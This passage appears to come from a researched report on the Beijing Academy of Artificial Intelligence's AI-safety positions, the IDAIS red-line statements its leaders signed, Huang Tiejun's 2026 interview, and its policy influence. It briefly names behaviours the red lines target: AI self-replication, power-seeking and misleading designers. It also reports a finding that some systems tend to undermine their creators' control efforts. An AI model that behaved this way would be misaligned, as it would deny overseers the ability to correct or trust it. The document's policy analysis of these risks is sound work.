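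A proper comparison would need the full programmes from 2021 onwards and a rule for classifying talks like Diffie's, which dealt with reliable software in general as much as with losing control of AI.

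## BAAI's policy positions and how the site reflects them

BAAI has put its name to a set of principles, a national association and a testing platform for AI safety. Its leaders have gone further and signed statements calling for outright limits on what AI systems may do. They signed as individuals, so these statements are not commitments by the academy.

### The academy's own commitments

In May 2019, six months after it opened, BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The document has 15 short principles on research, use and governance, and much of it resembles other ethics codes of the time. Three provisions bear on loss of control. They call for developers to keep making their systems more controllable, call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", and encourage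 continued research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. That was early for a government-backed institute to mention superintelligence. But the principles don't set a point at which a developer should stop, or provide any way to check compliance.

In February 2025 BAAI became one of eight founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists it as one of the group's three state-backed laboratories, alongside universities, research institutes and government think tanks. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

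The British and American institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks abroad, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* is harsher, calling it a loose network without a secretariat. Some members run their own tests, and Singer and colleagues name BAAI as one of three that had already done substantial evaluation work. These members' tests range from checking for output that China considers bad for its image to asking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

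Membership therefore commits BAAI to little, and the academy hasn't been prominent in the association's public events. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua organised the Paris launch event, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the university's institute for AI governance. CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on safety testing and standards in Shanghai in July 2026. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) mentions BAAI as a founder, but all the named speakers came from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. (More than 70 people took part, so BAAI may well have had someone in the room.)

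FlagSafe, a platform for the safety of large models that BAAI released in May 2026, is more practical. BAAI's partners on it include Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two other Beijing universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), a short newswire item, describes three parts: red-team attacks on models, blue-team work on defences, and "white-box" research into how a model works inside, an approach Max Tegmark had recommended at the 2023 conference.

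Taibo gives no test results and does not explain who contributed what. This matters because the platform brings together several research projects, and some of the partners were already strong in the field. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 key safety research groups, most of them at universities. To qualify, a group needed a senior author who had guided at least three papers on the safety of advanced models in about a year. Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University both had groups on the list. BAAI could therefore be more an organiser of safety research than a producer of it, even if FlagSafe is a real addition to Chinese work in the field.

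### What its leaders have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that end in joint statements. BAAI was the local partner for the second, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American safety research group FAR.AI, hosted it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun among the participants, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day the scientists took their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

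The signatories warned that unsafe AI could threaten humanity's existence "within our lifetimes". In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes creating new systems as capable as itself or more so
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
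- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines, or how likely it is to do so

They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. This applies to BAAI, which is a developer, but searches found no figure for what it spends on safety.

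Huang signed only the Beijing statement, as far as the IDAIS list of signatories shows. Zhang signed at Oxford in 2023 and at Beijing and then Venice in 2024. He appeared at Oxford as an adviser to BAAI, according to Tsinghua AIR, the university's institute for AI industry research. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, signed at Beijing and Venice. The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and wanted international arrangements for AI emergencies.

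The signatories at the next two dialogues are poorly documented. IDAIS labels only the former diplomat Fu Ying as a signatory at Shanghai in 2025, which can't be the full list for a joint statement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names several signatories of the 2026 statement, but none from BAAI.

It is unclear whether BAAI's leaders signed the London statement, which matters because part of it concerns open models, on which BAAI has built much of its reputation. The text, which Tsinghua AIR reprinted in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its signatories wanted models to be tested before release, and delayed if they prove too dangerous. They thought delay particularly important for the most advanced open-weight models, whose trained parameters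 anyone can download, because a developer can't recall them. BAAI could accept the recommendation and keep releasing weaker open models, but its strongest ones might have to wait.

The Beijing statement comes closest to a position of the academy itself. BAAI helped organise the meeting, and its founder, chairman and president all signed it. But searches found no evidence that BAAI has adopted the red lines as rules for its own laboratories.

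### Huang's interview in June 2026

Huang answered 24 questions from reporters at the BAAI Conference on 13 June 2026. 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) presents an edited version, which the outlet says keeps his meaning. In the article's introduction, Huang calls AI self-evolution "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), but he opposes excessive talk of danger. He also thinks people and AI may be able to coexist rationally, since AI needs electricity and humans need food.

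The first of these remarks fits the statement he signed. If a self-improving system is possible and nobody can control it, that is a very good reason to forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human approval. His dislike of alarm differs in tone from a text about existential risk but doesn't contradict it, because someone can take a danger seriously and still think that frightening the public does no good.

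Coexistence is harder to reconcile with the red lines, because the Beijing signatories wanted people to stay in charge and two coexisting parties may each act independently. Huang's reason for optimism is also weak, since power plants and farms can compete for land and water, and a system might resist correction for reasons unrelated to scarcity. His hope for coexistence is closer to his 2015 article on a machine "superbrain" than to the 2024 statement.

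Huang sounded much more confident about robots. He said that BAAI would never let machines act as they please, and that their behaviour must stay within a framework of rules. He said a robot's intentions would be completely transparent, and people could monitor its perceptions, actions and changes of state and intervene at every stage, like stopping a person before they move. But he added that safety protections were essential, because machines lack human reason and a sense of the law.

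He may have been calling only today's robots "controllable", which would be consistent with calling self-evolution "uncontrollable". The claim about intentions still goes too far. Engineers can record what a robot's sensors detect and which commands its motors receive, but they can't tell from that record why a neural network produced those commands. Huang's own 2021 paper traced part of the danger of AGI to models that nobody can interpret. According to IDAIS, the scientists at the 2025 Shanghai dialogue went further and said that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

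Huang said that nobody could credit a discovery entirely to AI until AI has self-awareness, because a person must first decide that a problem is worth solving. He expected it to become normal for people to pose a problem and leave the solution to AI. BAAI's research agent AREX fits this description. If a researcher starts the agent, approves its task and helps with the work, even a project to build a better AI system might not cross the red line on self-improvement. The red line would then apply only to systems acting alone, and a laboratory that wants to move fast could do so by approving every step.

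Official caution doesn't seem to explain Huang's reluctance to dwell on danger. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence. TC260 wrote this three months after the interview, so it is only weak evidence of what Huang felt free to say in June.

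### Influence on government policy

Analysts think the people around CnAISDA may have influenced China's leaders, but they give BAAI little of the credit. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Their main evidence is a speech by Xi Jinping, which they believe suggests that the group may be affecting the leadership's thinking. They single out three people, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, none of whom works for BAAI. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

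BAAI may gain indirectly from CnAISDA, which Singer and colleagues expect to matter mostly by raising the standing of its member institutions and their experts. They also suspect the government supports it largely to have a place in international discussions. In October 2025, the same three researchers still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025).

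A speech is weak evidence in any case, because the leadership had other sources for the same ideas. Concordia AI notes that a Party plenum tied AI safety to national security in July 2024, seven months before CnAISDA's launch. Premier Li Qiang talked about red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing dialogue, so the scientists in Beijing can't have introduced him to the idea there, although the earlier Oxford dialogue might have helped.

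IDAIS left a clearer trace in Chinese policy writing. After TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, wrote a commentary on it. Concordia AI reports that they quoted Hinton's warnings and the Venice dialogue, in a journal that a government cybersecurity centre oversees. Zhang and Wang had signed the Venice statement, so BAAI's leaders had a small part in reaching people who interpret government policy, alongside Yao, Fu, Xue and many other signatories.

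In its account of the CnAISDA launch, Concordia AI lists BAAI as one of eight members and attributes no particular policy to it. Concordia AI worked with BAAI on the 2023 forum and has no obvious reason to play down the academy's role.

### Comparing the positions with the site

Searches found no page on BAAI Community about the red lines, CnAISDA, FlagSafe or a government safety framework. They also found none of the site's pages on other subjects, so the lack of results is only weak evidence that the site didn't cover these events. It remains unknown whether the site reported them and, if so, how quickly, in whose words and with what criticism.

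Other accounts at least provide dates and points of comparison for anyone with access to the site's archive. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) appeared on 6 February, five days before the Paris event, so news of CnAISDA was already available before the event. Among government documents, the second version of TC260's framework, from September 2025, is a good test. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

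| Event | Earliest useful date | BAAI's part | A point that full coverage should raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | 10–11 March 2024 | Partner; three leaders signed | The demand to spend a third of research budgets on safety |
| CnAISDA launch | 6 February 2025 | Founding member | Unconfirmed government backing and few signs of a testing role |
| Second TC260 framework | September 2025 | None found | The risk that people abuse open models, which BAAI also releases |
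| FlagSafe | 9 May 2026 | Released it with partners | Test results, and which partner did what |

A delay of a few weeks would not prove that the editors were reluctant. Tsinghua AIR posted the London statement on 27 May 2026, more than five weeks after the meeting, even though its founding dean had helped convene the meeting. The institute put his name in the headline and printed the full statement in Chinese and English, which shows that a site can promote its owner and still give readers the primary text.

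There is a good case for reading BAAI Community as the academy's voice. BAAI runs the site, and even reposts are there because someone accepted them or left them up. The academy can also use a record on safety, as its response to the Entity List showed. Articles about red lines or FlagSafe help build that record, particularly if they omit the awkward question of how much BAAI spends on safety.

The main reason to treat the site as a research notice board is that its likely contributors disagree so much. In 2023 BAAI prominently featured talks by both Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagreed about whether people could control far more capable AI. If the site carries recordings of both talks, at least one contains a position that BAAI does not share. BAAI's leaders don't give editors a single position to follow either. Huang has called self-evolution uncontrollable, while Zhang has suggested that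 smarter models can make things safer.

Both descriptions could be right for different items, but reposts that criticise BAAI itself would be the most informative. Hinton's warnings would be weak evidence, because hosting a famous speaker reflects well on BAAI even when he is pessimistic. Reposting criticism of CnAISDA as an empty network, or questions about what BAAI had contributed to FlagSafe, would be much stronger evidence that the editors publish views unwelcome to the academy.
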